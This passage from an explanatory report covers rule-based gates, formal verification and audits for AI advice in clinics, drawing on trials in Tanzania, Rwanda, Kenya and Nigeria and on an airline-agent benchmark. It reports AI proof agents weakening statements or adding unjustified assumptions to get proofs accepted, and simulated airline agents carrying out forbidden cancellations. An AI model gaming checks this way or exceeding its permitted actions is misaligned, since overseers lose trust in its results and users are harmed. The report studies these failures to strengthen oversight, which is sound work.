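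Two theorems address the common worries that a program can get around a gate and that a gate interferes with permitted work. The first shows that no program in the model can act on the outside world before the checks have run. The second shows that when the checks permit everything a program does, the gate does not change its results.

The safety theorem holds whatever the checks contain. A policy that approved every action would satisfy it, because the checks would still run first. The theorems also don't cover what a health worker should see after the checks block an action. In McCann's model, a blocked program runs forever without doing anything, which would look like a crash on a tablet.

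The trusted base includes Rocq's proof checker, a library of definitions and the software that runs the gate. McCann compared that software with a verified description of it on more than 70,000 randomly generated sequences of actions and found no disagreements. By the same calculation as for the drone networks, this gives 99 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 15,000 such sequences would cause a disagreement. This is good evidence, but it is weaker than a proof, and the random sequences may not resemble real use.

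AWS publishes the policy language Cedar as free, open-source software. Its developers have used Lean to prove properties of a model of Cedar, and they test the working engine against that model with random inputs. A clinic that uses Cedar benefits from this work without employing a proof specialist.

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it. However, Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error. Suppose a clinic has one rule that permits ordinary doses and another that forbids the drug when a kidney measurement is below 30. If the measurement is missing, the second rule causes an error and the first can still permit the dose. The clinic can avoid this by writing the first rule to permit the dose only when a measurement is recorded. Cedar can also check rules against a description of the data, which catches many such mistakes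 before the rules are put into use.

### Proofs written by AI

Specialists used to write nearly all machine-checked proofs by hand. Donaldson, who began working on formal methods in 2003, considers the frontier models of late 2025 a step change. With help from one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, he proved a substantial result in Lean, a proof assistant he had never used before. In *You Don’t Know Jack About Formal Verification*, Graciolli and Amin argue that AI is removing the largest barrier to software whose business rules are mathematically guaranteed.

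As supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI point out, the clinic doesn't have to trust the AI that writes a proof. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can quickly check that 83 × 97 is right, even if the answer came from an unreliable source. Similarly, a proof checker rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow, so a faulty proof wastes only the time and computing power spent on it.

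The reported savings vary enormously:

| Project | Task | Effort or saving | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category Labs | prove the fee rule again | AI does over 95% of the proof | company's guess |
| Theorem | translate Rocq code into Lean and prove the translation correct | 350 times faster than by hand | company's claim |
| Galois | verify about 1,200 lines of network security code | days or weeks instead of person-years | aim |

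The speed-up in Theorem's *lf-lean* depended on people being able to define one specification, that the Lean version has to match the original, and apply it to every translation. More recently, Theorem worked with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to prove that code in 123 open-source libraries doesn't crash. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, places where other programs can call the libraries, and depend on stated assumptions and limits on the inputs. "Doesn't crash" also means much the same for every library, whereas a clinic has to write a separate specification for each drug, so it shouldn't expect to save as much.

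*High Voltage* describes a project by Galois, a company that specialises in verification. The project, funded by the think tank RAND, is a harder test because the code is already in use in Linux. If the attempt fails, Galois plans to publish what went wrong. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* more cautiously estimates a speed-up of 3 to 10 times for existing software over the next few years.

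AI still seems to help experts more than beginners. In Galois's earlier *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Claude completed many difficult steps but needed an expert to manage the project. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that checking everything by machine made AI-assisted development more productive, but its evidence comes from one formal-methods specialist, so the result may not hold for others.

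Existing benchmarks don't fill this gap. VeriBench, described in *can we secure ai with formal methods* (2025), has 113 tasks that require an AI to produce code, tests, theorems and proofs in Lean. Each task starts from a Python program or its description, whereas the clinic starts from a guideline that may be vague and will change. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* calls for new benchmarks that include both ambiguous specifications and changing software.

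### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker can't detect a mistake in the specification. One of Nagashima's examples is a sorting program, whose output must be in order and must contain the same items as the input. If the programmer forgot to specify the second requirement, the checker would accept a proof that a program met the specification even if it always returned an empty list.

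Specialists make such mistakes too. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including one for encryption at AWS.

AI adds a further risk because it may change the statement it has to prove to make the proof easier. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found that AI agents tended to weaken the statement or add unjustified assumptions if this got the proof accepted. At the clinic, an agent might add the assumption that every child weighs at least 10 kg. The checker would accept the proof, but the proof would not cover an 8 kg baby.

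Proof assistants also let authors leave gaps. In Lean, the command "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, so an incomplete file can pass a basic check. Before accepting a proof, the clinic's programmer should have the proof assistant list every assumption behind the final theorem.

The doctor needs to understand the theorem and its assumptions but doesn't need to read the proof, which may run to hundreds of lines. The doctor can check the theorem and assumptions by going through about 30 cases, including doses just inside and just outside each limit, and writing down the right verdict before seeing the program's. At two minutes a case, this takes an hour. The check is more important when AI writes the proof, because a person who spent weeks proving the theorem might have noticed a mistake in the specification.

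### When the guideline changes

Suppose a new edition of the guideline lowers the maximum single dose from 15 to 12.5 mg per kilogram. The programmer changes one number, repeats the exhaustive test and compares the old and new verdicts for every case. For a 12 kg child, only doses above 150 mg and up to 180 mg should change from "allow" to "block". Any other difference means the edit had an unintended effect.

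The printed chart is easier to overlook. Its 150 mg dose for every child from 10 to 15 kg now exceeds the maximum for those under 12 kg. No single dose suits the whole group, because the heaviest child needs at least 150 mg and the lightest may have at most 125 mg. The clinic could print 120 mg for children from 10 kg to just under 12 kg, and 150 mg for those from 12 to 15 kg. The daily limit may also need revising, but only a doctor can decide that.

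Clinics without a connection receive the change late. Suppose a health programme delivers rules on a memory stick every 30 days. If the rules expire after 40 days, a clinic that misses one delivery will have no valid rules for 20 days, and its gate must escalate every case during that time. If they expire after 70 days, the clinic can miss one delivery and still have valid rules, but it may use an outdated limit for up to ten weeks. The programme can choose the longer period if it also has a faster way to announce urgent changes, such as a text message that tells workers to follow a new paper chart.

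### A first-year budget

The table compares three ways for one clinic to run a dozen rules for a year, with three guideline updates. All the hours are illustrative.

| Task | Own code | Open-source engine | Hosted service |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decide and word the rules | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Write the gate and monitor, or connect them to the engine or service | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| Test the rules and review them with a doctor | 25 | 20 | 20 |
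| Install, train staff and prepare for failures | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Make three guideline updates | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| Keep other software up to date | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| **Total hours** | **134** | **148** | **138** |
| **Cost at $50 an hour** | **$6,700** | **$7,400** | **$6,900** |

The hosted service also charges fees, usually quoted per thousand or per million checks. At 40 suggestions a day, the clinic makes 14,600 checks a year, so even a price of one cent per check would add only $146.

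The totals are too close, and the assumptions too rough, to choose an option on cost. The hosted service is unsuitable for a clinic that often loses its connection, unless the tablet has a local copy of the rules. An engine like Cedar makes more sense for an organisation with many rules about who may do what, such as a lender with several branches. The clinic's own code is probably the best choice for a dozen numerical limits on one tablet, because the programmer can test every single-dose case and the next programmer can read the whole gate in an afternoon.

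A machine-checked proof of the monitor would cost an extra $16,000, more than twice the rest of the budget, if a specialist needed four 40-hour weeks at an assumed $100 an hour. If AI cut the work to 20 hours, the proof would cost $2,000. Some small organisations could afford that, but deciding and wording the rules would still take 40 hours.

These totals exclude the time clinicians spend on escalated cases, which is about 122 hours a year at the earlier rate of 20 minutes a day.

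They also leave out legal advice. Lending and some medical uses can count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. High-risk duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A gate's log can be useful evidence, but Koch cautions that such records alone don't establish compliance.

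### One set of rules for many clinics

Most of the work in the budget would be the same at any clinic that follows the same guideline. If 50 clinics each write their own code, they spend 6,700 hours in the first year. If one team instead spends 300 hours on a shared library of rules, and each clinic spends 30 hours installing it and checking it against local practice, the total falls to 1,800 hours. The team could also justify a proof by hand, since 160 hours of specialist work comes to just over three hours per clinic.

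The World Health Organization already publishes some of its recommendations in machine-readable form, as SMART Guidelines. Maintenance is often hard to fund. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that everyone who uses an open-source program benefits from its verification, but its maintainers bear most of the cost. Each clinic has a reason to wait for another to pay, so a health ministry or a foundation is a more likely sponsor.

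A shared library also spreads mistakes, such as a mistyped dose limit, to all 50 clinics. The maintainers can reduce this risk by using double entry for each table and sending every new version to a few clinics first. Clinics also need a way to record local differences, such as the hospital's 500 mg limit, separately from the shared rules, so that the next update doesn't erase them.

For each rule, the library should include the guideline sentence and edition it is based on, the exact condition, the name of the doctor who approved it, and a set of test cases with the correct verdicts. The test cases are useful even to a clinic that can't use the library's code. A programmer can run them against a spreadsheet, a Cedar policy or a few lines of C, and a doctor can check them without reading the implementation.

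## Errors stopped, false alarms and ignored warnings in practice

A doctor can confirm from test cases that a rule gives the right verdicts. Whether the rule prevents harm in daily use also depends on how often anyone proposes a forbidden action, how often the rule stops a harmless one, and whether people act on its warnings. Researchers have measured some of this in simulations with software agents and some in clinics in Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania.

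### Four gates at a simulated airline desk

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. One language model plays the airline's agent and another plays the passenger. The agent is given the airline's written policy, but the booking software doesn't enforce it. If the agent tries to cancel a ticket that can't be cancelled under the policy, the software cancels it and reports success.

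In 78 per cent of the failures, the database ended up wrong even though no tool had reported an error. Reddy and colleagues call these silent wrong-state failures. An airline reading the transcript would see a polite conversation and a request that appeared to be completed.

Each of the four gates looks up the booking and applies one rule. One allows a cancellation only if the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken make the booking eligible. Another checks baggage changes, a third stops any change to the number of passengers, and the last requires the agent to read a record before altering it. When a gate blocks a change, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

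With gpt-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, the agent attempted each of 50 tasks five times. It succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6 per cent) without the gates and 105 (42.0 per cent) with them. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it completed on all five attempts from 8 to 26 per cent.

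The improvement came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 per cent, which could be chance. In one task the passenger lies to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without them in at most one of 16, because the gate checks the database rather than relying on what the passenger says. In another task the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted solution and failed all five attempts.

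The stronger model gpt-5.2 also proposed forbidden changes, and the gates blocked something in 43 of its 250 runs. Its success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent with the gates. Reddy and colleagues treat this improvement as suggestive because they did not repeat the test and the plausible range runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. Three tasks went worse with the gates, in runs where a gate had intervened.

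### One good rule and one bad one

Reddy and colleagues also compared each block with the benchmark's correct solution. They counted a block as false if the correct solution makes the blocked change, and as right if it doesn't. The comparison covered the four gates and a fifth, for basic economy tickets, that they had considered but left out of the main test.

| Gate | Blocks | Right | False | Precision (share right) | Change in success when removed |
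|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger number | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% | +4 |

Together the five gates were right in 257 of 320 blocks, or 80 per cent. The baggage gate did much worse than this overall rate, refusing 40 legitimate changes and stopping only two forbidden ones.

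Only removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate. Removing the passenger gate raised it by 4 points, even though all nine of that gate's blocks were correct. The increase may be due to chance, or the agent may have been unable to finish those tasks after being blocked. An airline should probably keep the passenger gate anyway, because it prevents forbidden changes even if the passenger's request then fails.

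Gates helped only where the software would otherwise have carried out the forbidden action. In the benchmark's retail tasks, the shop's tools already reject many forbidden requests with an error message. With gates added, successes fell from 40 to 37 in 64 runs, a difference that could be due to chance, and much of it is explained by a bug in one gate. On BFCL, a benchmark of general tool use, Reddy and colleagues' gate blocked nothing in 200 cases. A small organisation should therefore try the forbidden action in its existing software before writing a rule. If the clinic's records program already rejects a prescription that lacks the patient's weight, a second check adds no protection and could introduce bugs.

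The simulation leaves out much of what makes gates difficult in practice. Its database is correct by construction, without the mistyped weights and missing doses found in a clinic's records. It doesn't include tired employees who have already dismissed ten warnings that morning, and false blocks don't harm its simulated passengers. The improvement also depends on how often the tasks tempt the agent to break a rule. On eight tasks chosen for that temptation, success rose by 30 points instead of 12.

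Reddy and colleagues list further limits. They wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks. They did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would work just as well. Some of the benefit may also come from the explanation the agent receives after a block. The cancellation result is still good evidence that a few lines of code can stop a mistake that a language model makes repeatedly.

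### Electronic guidelines in Tanzania and Rwanda

Clinics have used fixed rules for much longer than they have used language models. ePOCT+, a tablet program for treating sick children, prompts the health worker for symptoms, lists the tests to do, and uses fixed rules to propose a diagnosis and treatment. The worker can reject any proposal, so the program never blocks a decision.

*A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial covering 44,306 consultations at 40 Tanzanian health facilities, which were randomly assigned to use ePOCT+ or continue as usual. Health workers prescribed antibiotics in 23.2 per cent of first consultations with the program and 70.1 per cent without it. A week later, 3.7 per cent of children in the ePOCT+ group had not improved or had needed an unplanned hospital stay,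 compared with 3.8 per cent in the other group. The program's rules therefore prevented many unnecessary prescriptions with no sign of slower recovery.

Nearly a quarter of children at the ePOCT+ facilities were treated without the program, and the 23.2 per cent prescription rate excludes them. Even if all of them had received an antibiotic, prescriptions would still have been about 34 percentage points lower than at the other facilities. Health workers also recorded their own prescriptions, which might make the reduction look larger than it was. In a smaller study, summarised in the systematic review *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, observers attended 450 consultations with children under five and saw antibiotics prescribed in 37.3 per cent of those at ePOCT+ facilities and 76.4 per cent of those elsewhere. The observed rate with ePOCT+ is higher than the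 one health workers recorded, but the difference between the groups is still large. With the program, 81.9 per cent of antibiotic decisions were appropriate, compared with 51.4 per cent without it.

*Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 health centres in Rwanda that used ePOCT+ with 16 that started using it five months later. Antibiotic prescriptions were again far lower with ePOCT+, at 24.5 per cent against 70.5 per cent. But severe outcomes, mostly unplanned hospital stays, were more common, at 0.66 per cent against 0.36 per cent. This difference did not appear when the researchers compared the later centres before and after they adopted ePOCT+, which suggests that the first group had sicker patients to begin with. The researchers had not assigned the centres at random,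 so they can't rule out that ePOCT+ caused harm.

Neither trial isolates the effect of the rules. The ePOCT+ facilities also received extra blood tests, devices to measure oxygen levels, training, and regular feedback that compared them with other facilities, so a clinic that copied only the rules should not expect the Tanzanian result. The review *Electronic Clinical Decision Support Tools* describes the results of randomised trials of similar programs as mixed, and Tan and colleagues cite studies in five other countries that found smaller reductions in antibiotic use or none.

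### Language models as a second opinion

In 2019 Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, began adding decision trees for some common conditions to its records software. Within a year, the trees and other improvements had raised compliance with guidelines from about 40 per cent, the national level, to more than 90 per cent. But the trees covered too few situations, so Penda added AI Consult, a language model that reads the clinician's notes during the visit and points out possible errors.

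*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without AI Consult. Physicians who read the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in visits that used the tool. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, which made the model. Patients' reports did not differ clearly between the groups, with 3.8 per cent of the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others saying they were not feeling better.

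*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial at Penda that looked for an effect on patients' health. The trial assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The tool improved the notes but had no clear effect on patients. Failure was so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. According to the medical reference service Epocrates, detecting one in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

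*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Kano, Nigeria, suggests another reason better notes may not mean better care. Health workers at two clinics wrote a treatment plan, read comments from a language model and then revised the plan. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both plans without knowing which one the model had influenced. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients and were pleased with the advice. University physicians who saw only the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no significant rise in the number of infections and anaemia cases the workers detected.

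This weakens the evidence from the first Penda study, which also relied on people reading notes. A language model can make a plan more complete and consistent with what the worker wrote down, even if the worker missed the important symptom. A gate has the same limitation, because it checks only what somebody recorded.

None of these clinical trials tested a gate between a learned model and a health worker. ePOCT+ applies fixed rules without a learned model, and AI Consult uses a learned model to check a health worker's work. The trials are therefore better evidence about how people respond to a machine's advice than about how many errors a dose gate would stop.

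### Handing over the doubtful cases

A gate that escalates doubtful cases leaves fewer errors among the rest, but someone has to handle the escalated ones. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this tradeoff on 5,000 notes about bone and joint problems, written in English, Hindi or Punjabi. A small language model sorted each note into one of six categories. Fixed rules then accepted the answer only if the model was confident, the note mentioned symptoms that fit the category, and the language posed no particular risk of misreading.

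| | Accept every answer | Use the rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers accepted | 5,000 | about 3,615 |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 1,425 | about 564 |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 71.5% | 84.4% |
| Cases left for a person | 0 | about 1,385 |

The rules removed 60 per cent of the wrong answers from the automatic route. Of the 1,385 cases sent for review, about 861 (roughly five in eight) were wrong and 524 were right. Reviewing them at one minute per case would take 23 hours. Ali and colleagues worked from old records, so nobody did this review, and a reviewer would also make mistakes.

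The model's accuracy on these 5,000 notes is surprisingly low. It is sixteen percentage points below the 87.9 per cent that Ali and colleagues report for the full test set. They say they drew the notes from that set at random, which would normally produce a difference of about one point. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, the rules would have fewer errors to catch, and more of the cases they hand over would be correct.

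Some systems have not reached this stage of testing. In *Medi-Gemma*, Quadri, Xue and colleagues (2026) describe a wound care assistant that combines a language model with fixed checks. They used representative records and simulated workflows to check that each part did its job. They report no miss or false-alarm rates, and no use in a live clinic.

Two details of Medi-Gemma show why such rates matter. It matches words such as "pus" and "odor" to a high-risk category, so a note containing "no pus, no odor" could raise a false alarm. It also replaces missing numbers with zero for its dashboard, so an unmeasured wound could look healed. Testing it on a few dozen real notes would probably show how often either happens.

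### Nine true alarms and fifty false ones

Even a gate with good error rates can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals break a rule, and the gate misses 10 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of permitted proposals. It catches 9 of the 10 violations. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 990, which is about 50. The share of alarms that are true is

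$$\frac{9}{9+49.5}\approx 0.15$$

so a worker who looks into every alarm finds nothing wrong about six times out of seven. At the clinic's 40 suggestions a day, this means two or three alarms a day and a true one about every third day.

| Violations per 1,000 proposals | Permitted proposals wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
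| 10 | 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 9 | 5 | 65% |

The third row implies that if the clinic replaces its dosing model with one that breaks the rule a tenth as often, the share of alarms that are true falls from 15 to 2 per cent, even though the gate works as well as before. Workers would then have good reason to stop paying attention to alarms, just when the remaining violations had become rare and unexpected.

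A more sensitive gate can stop fewer violations if its false alarms lead workers to ignore warnings. Suppose workers who see mostly false alarms act on only one in five warnings. They would stop about two of the 9 violations the gate catches. A less sensitive gate might miss 30 per cent of violations but wrongly flag only 0.5 per cent of permitted proposals, which gives 7 true alarms and 5 false ones. If workers acted on nine out of ten of those, they would stop about six violations.

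Rules that compare recorded numbers largely avoid this problem. A correct dose gate never flags a permitted dose, so its false alarms come from wrong records or from a limit that doesn't suit the patient. The 5 per cent is more typical of rules that rely on a model to read a note.

### Why people ignore good advice

Health workers in these studies often set the software's advice aside:

| Study | Advice | What the health workers did |
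|---|---|---|
| Kulinkina and colleagues, Rwanda | diagnoses proposed by fixed rules | rejected about 25% |
| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | a language model's comments on a plan | followed about a third |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya | 1,000 serious warnings from a language model | followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all |

These figures cover broad advice about diagnosis and treatment, so they are only a rough guide to how workers would respond to a narrow warning such as "dose above the maximum".

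Experts rated 92 per cent of the Kenyan warnings as safe and appropriate, and considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. In most of those cases the clinician had followed at least part of the advice. In Nigeria, the model's suggestions moved a plan away from the physician's tests and prescriptions about as often as they moved it closer. The workers were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful suggestions, so human review of a model's suggestions may be a weak safeguard.

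In Rwanda, staff rarely rejected an antibiotic that ePOCT+ proposed, but about a quarter of the antibiotics they prescribed were ones it had not proposed. Kulinkina and colleagues think unusual cases can't explain so many, and attribute them to staff continuing to rely on clinical judgement. Some staff also had to enter the same patient in paper registers and other software, so using ePOCT+ added work to a busy day.

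Penda worked out when to show warnings by trial and error. It first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it embarrassing to change. So Penda moved the check to the moment the clinician finishes each part of the notes. In an early version, closing one warning could trigger another about notes the clinician was still writing. That version also warned so often about missing details of the patient's history that Penda relaxed the threshold.

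### Advising, asking for a reason and blocking

A gate can show its result and let the worker carry on, require a response before the worker continues, or block the action. AI Consult uses the first two. Moderate concerns appear as a yellow bell that the clinician can ignore, and serious ones open a red window that the clinician must acknowledge. An earlier version gave advice only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits. During the newer version's study, the share of visits in the AI group that began with a red warning fell from 45 to 35 per cent, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid some errors.

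Acknowledging a warning takes one click, so it doesn't show that anyone has read it. Requiring a short written reason takes longer, but the clinic can learn from the reasons. At 20 seconds each, writing reasons for the 59 alarms in the earlier example would take about 20 minutes per 1,000 proposals. If workers keep writing "weight was wrong", the clinic has a problem with its scales or its data entry. If they all write "ok", the clinic has learned nothing and should probably drop the requirement.

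Blocking works even when nobody is paying attention, but it also enforces every false alarm. Let *H* be the average harm when a violation goes ahead and *W* the average harm of a false block. If the choice is between blocking every flagged proposal and allowing them all, blocking is better when

$$9H > 49.5W$$

that is, when a violation does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a false block. For the airline's baggage gate, with 2 right blocks and 40 false ones, the factor would be 20. For its cancellation gate, any harm at all would justify blocking.

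The value of *W* depends on where the clinic is. A false block in a city hospital may lead to a five-minute phone call to a pharmacist. In a village with one health worker and no signal, it may mean that a child with pneumonia gets no antibiotic. Sending the child to hospital is often not a realistic alternative. In Rwanda, fewer than 15 per cent of the children whom health workers referred were admitted to hospital within a week, and in Tanzania the figure was between 17 and 20 per cent. Some of the others may have recovered or seen a doctor without being admitted, but many probably never arrived.

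The clinic could therefore block outright only when a rule is rarely wrong and a violation is serious, as with a recorded allergy or the daily maximum. The message should show the value that caused the block, so that a worker who sees "weight 8 kg" can correct a typing error and try again. For less reliable rules, the worker could continue after giving a reason. The clinic could then no longer guarantee that the tablet never recommends a dose above the limit, only that every such dose has a recorded reason and the name of the person who gave that reason.

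### Auditing one rule at a time

The baggage gate shows why a clinic needs separate figures for each rule. Besides the values and the verdict, the log should record which rule raised each alarm, what the worker did next and, for a sample, whether a doctor thinks the alarm was right. Reddy and colleagues' gates run in a fixed order, and the check ends when one raises an alarm. A later rule can therefore look unnecessary in the log because an earlier one always raises the alarm first. For an audit, the clinic should run every rule on every proposal and record all the verdicts. It should also count crashes, since the airline gates allowed the change whenever a rule crashed.

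A new rule can run silently for a few weeks before anyone sees its alarms. If a doctor reviews 29 of them and finds all 29 right, the calculation used for the drone networks gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in ten is false. A rule that flags one suggestion in a hundred would take about 15 working weeks to produce 29 alarms at one clinic, so clinics with the same rules should pool their logs. By the same calculation, up to 28 per cent of the passenger gate's blocks could be false, even though all nine observed were right. For the cancellation gate, which was right in all 161 of its blocks, the upper limit is about 2 per cent. That limit is a little optimistic because many of the 161 blocks came from repeated runs of the same tasks.

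Misses are harder to find because they raise no alarm. In the earlier example, about 941 proposals pass without an alarm and one of them is a violation. A doctor who reads 100 of them at random has an 11 per cent chance of seeing it. The clinic can test for misses more efficiently by taking old cases, changing the dose or adding an allergy so that they break the rule, and counting how many the gate catches. For a rule that depends on a model's reading of notes, the clinic needs confirmed real cases, as it does for calibration.

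The Nigerian study suggests that a doctor who reads only the log may approve a verdict that matches the notes but is wrong for the patient. For a small part of the sample, the clinic should therefore ask the person who examined the child, repeat the measurement or wait for a test result.

If workers often override a rule and the doctor agrees with them, the clinic should rewrite the rule or make it advice. If the doctor disagrees with them, the rule may be sound, and the clinic should look at the warning's wording, its timing or the workers' training. Replaying old cases with one rule switched off shows which proposals only that rule would stop. The clinic should repeat the audit when it changes the model, because a different model makes different mistakes, and a rule that was useful for the old one may now produce mostly false alarms.
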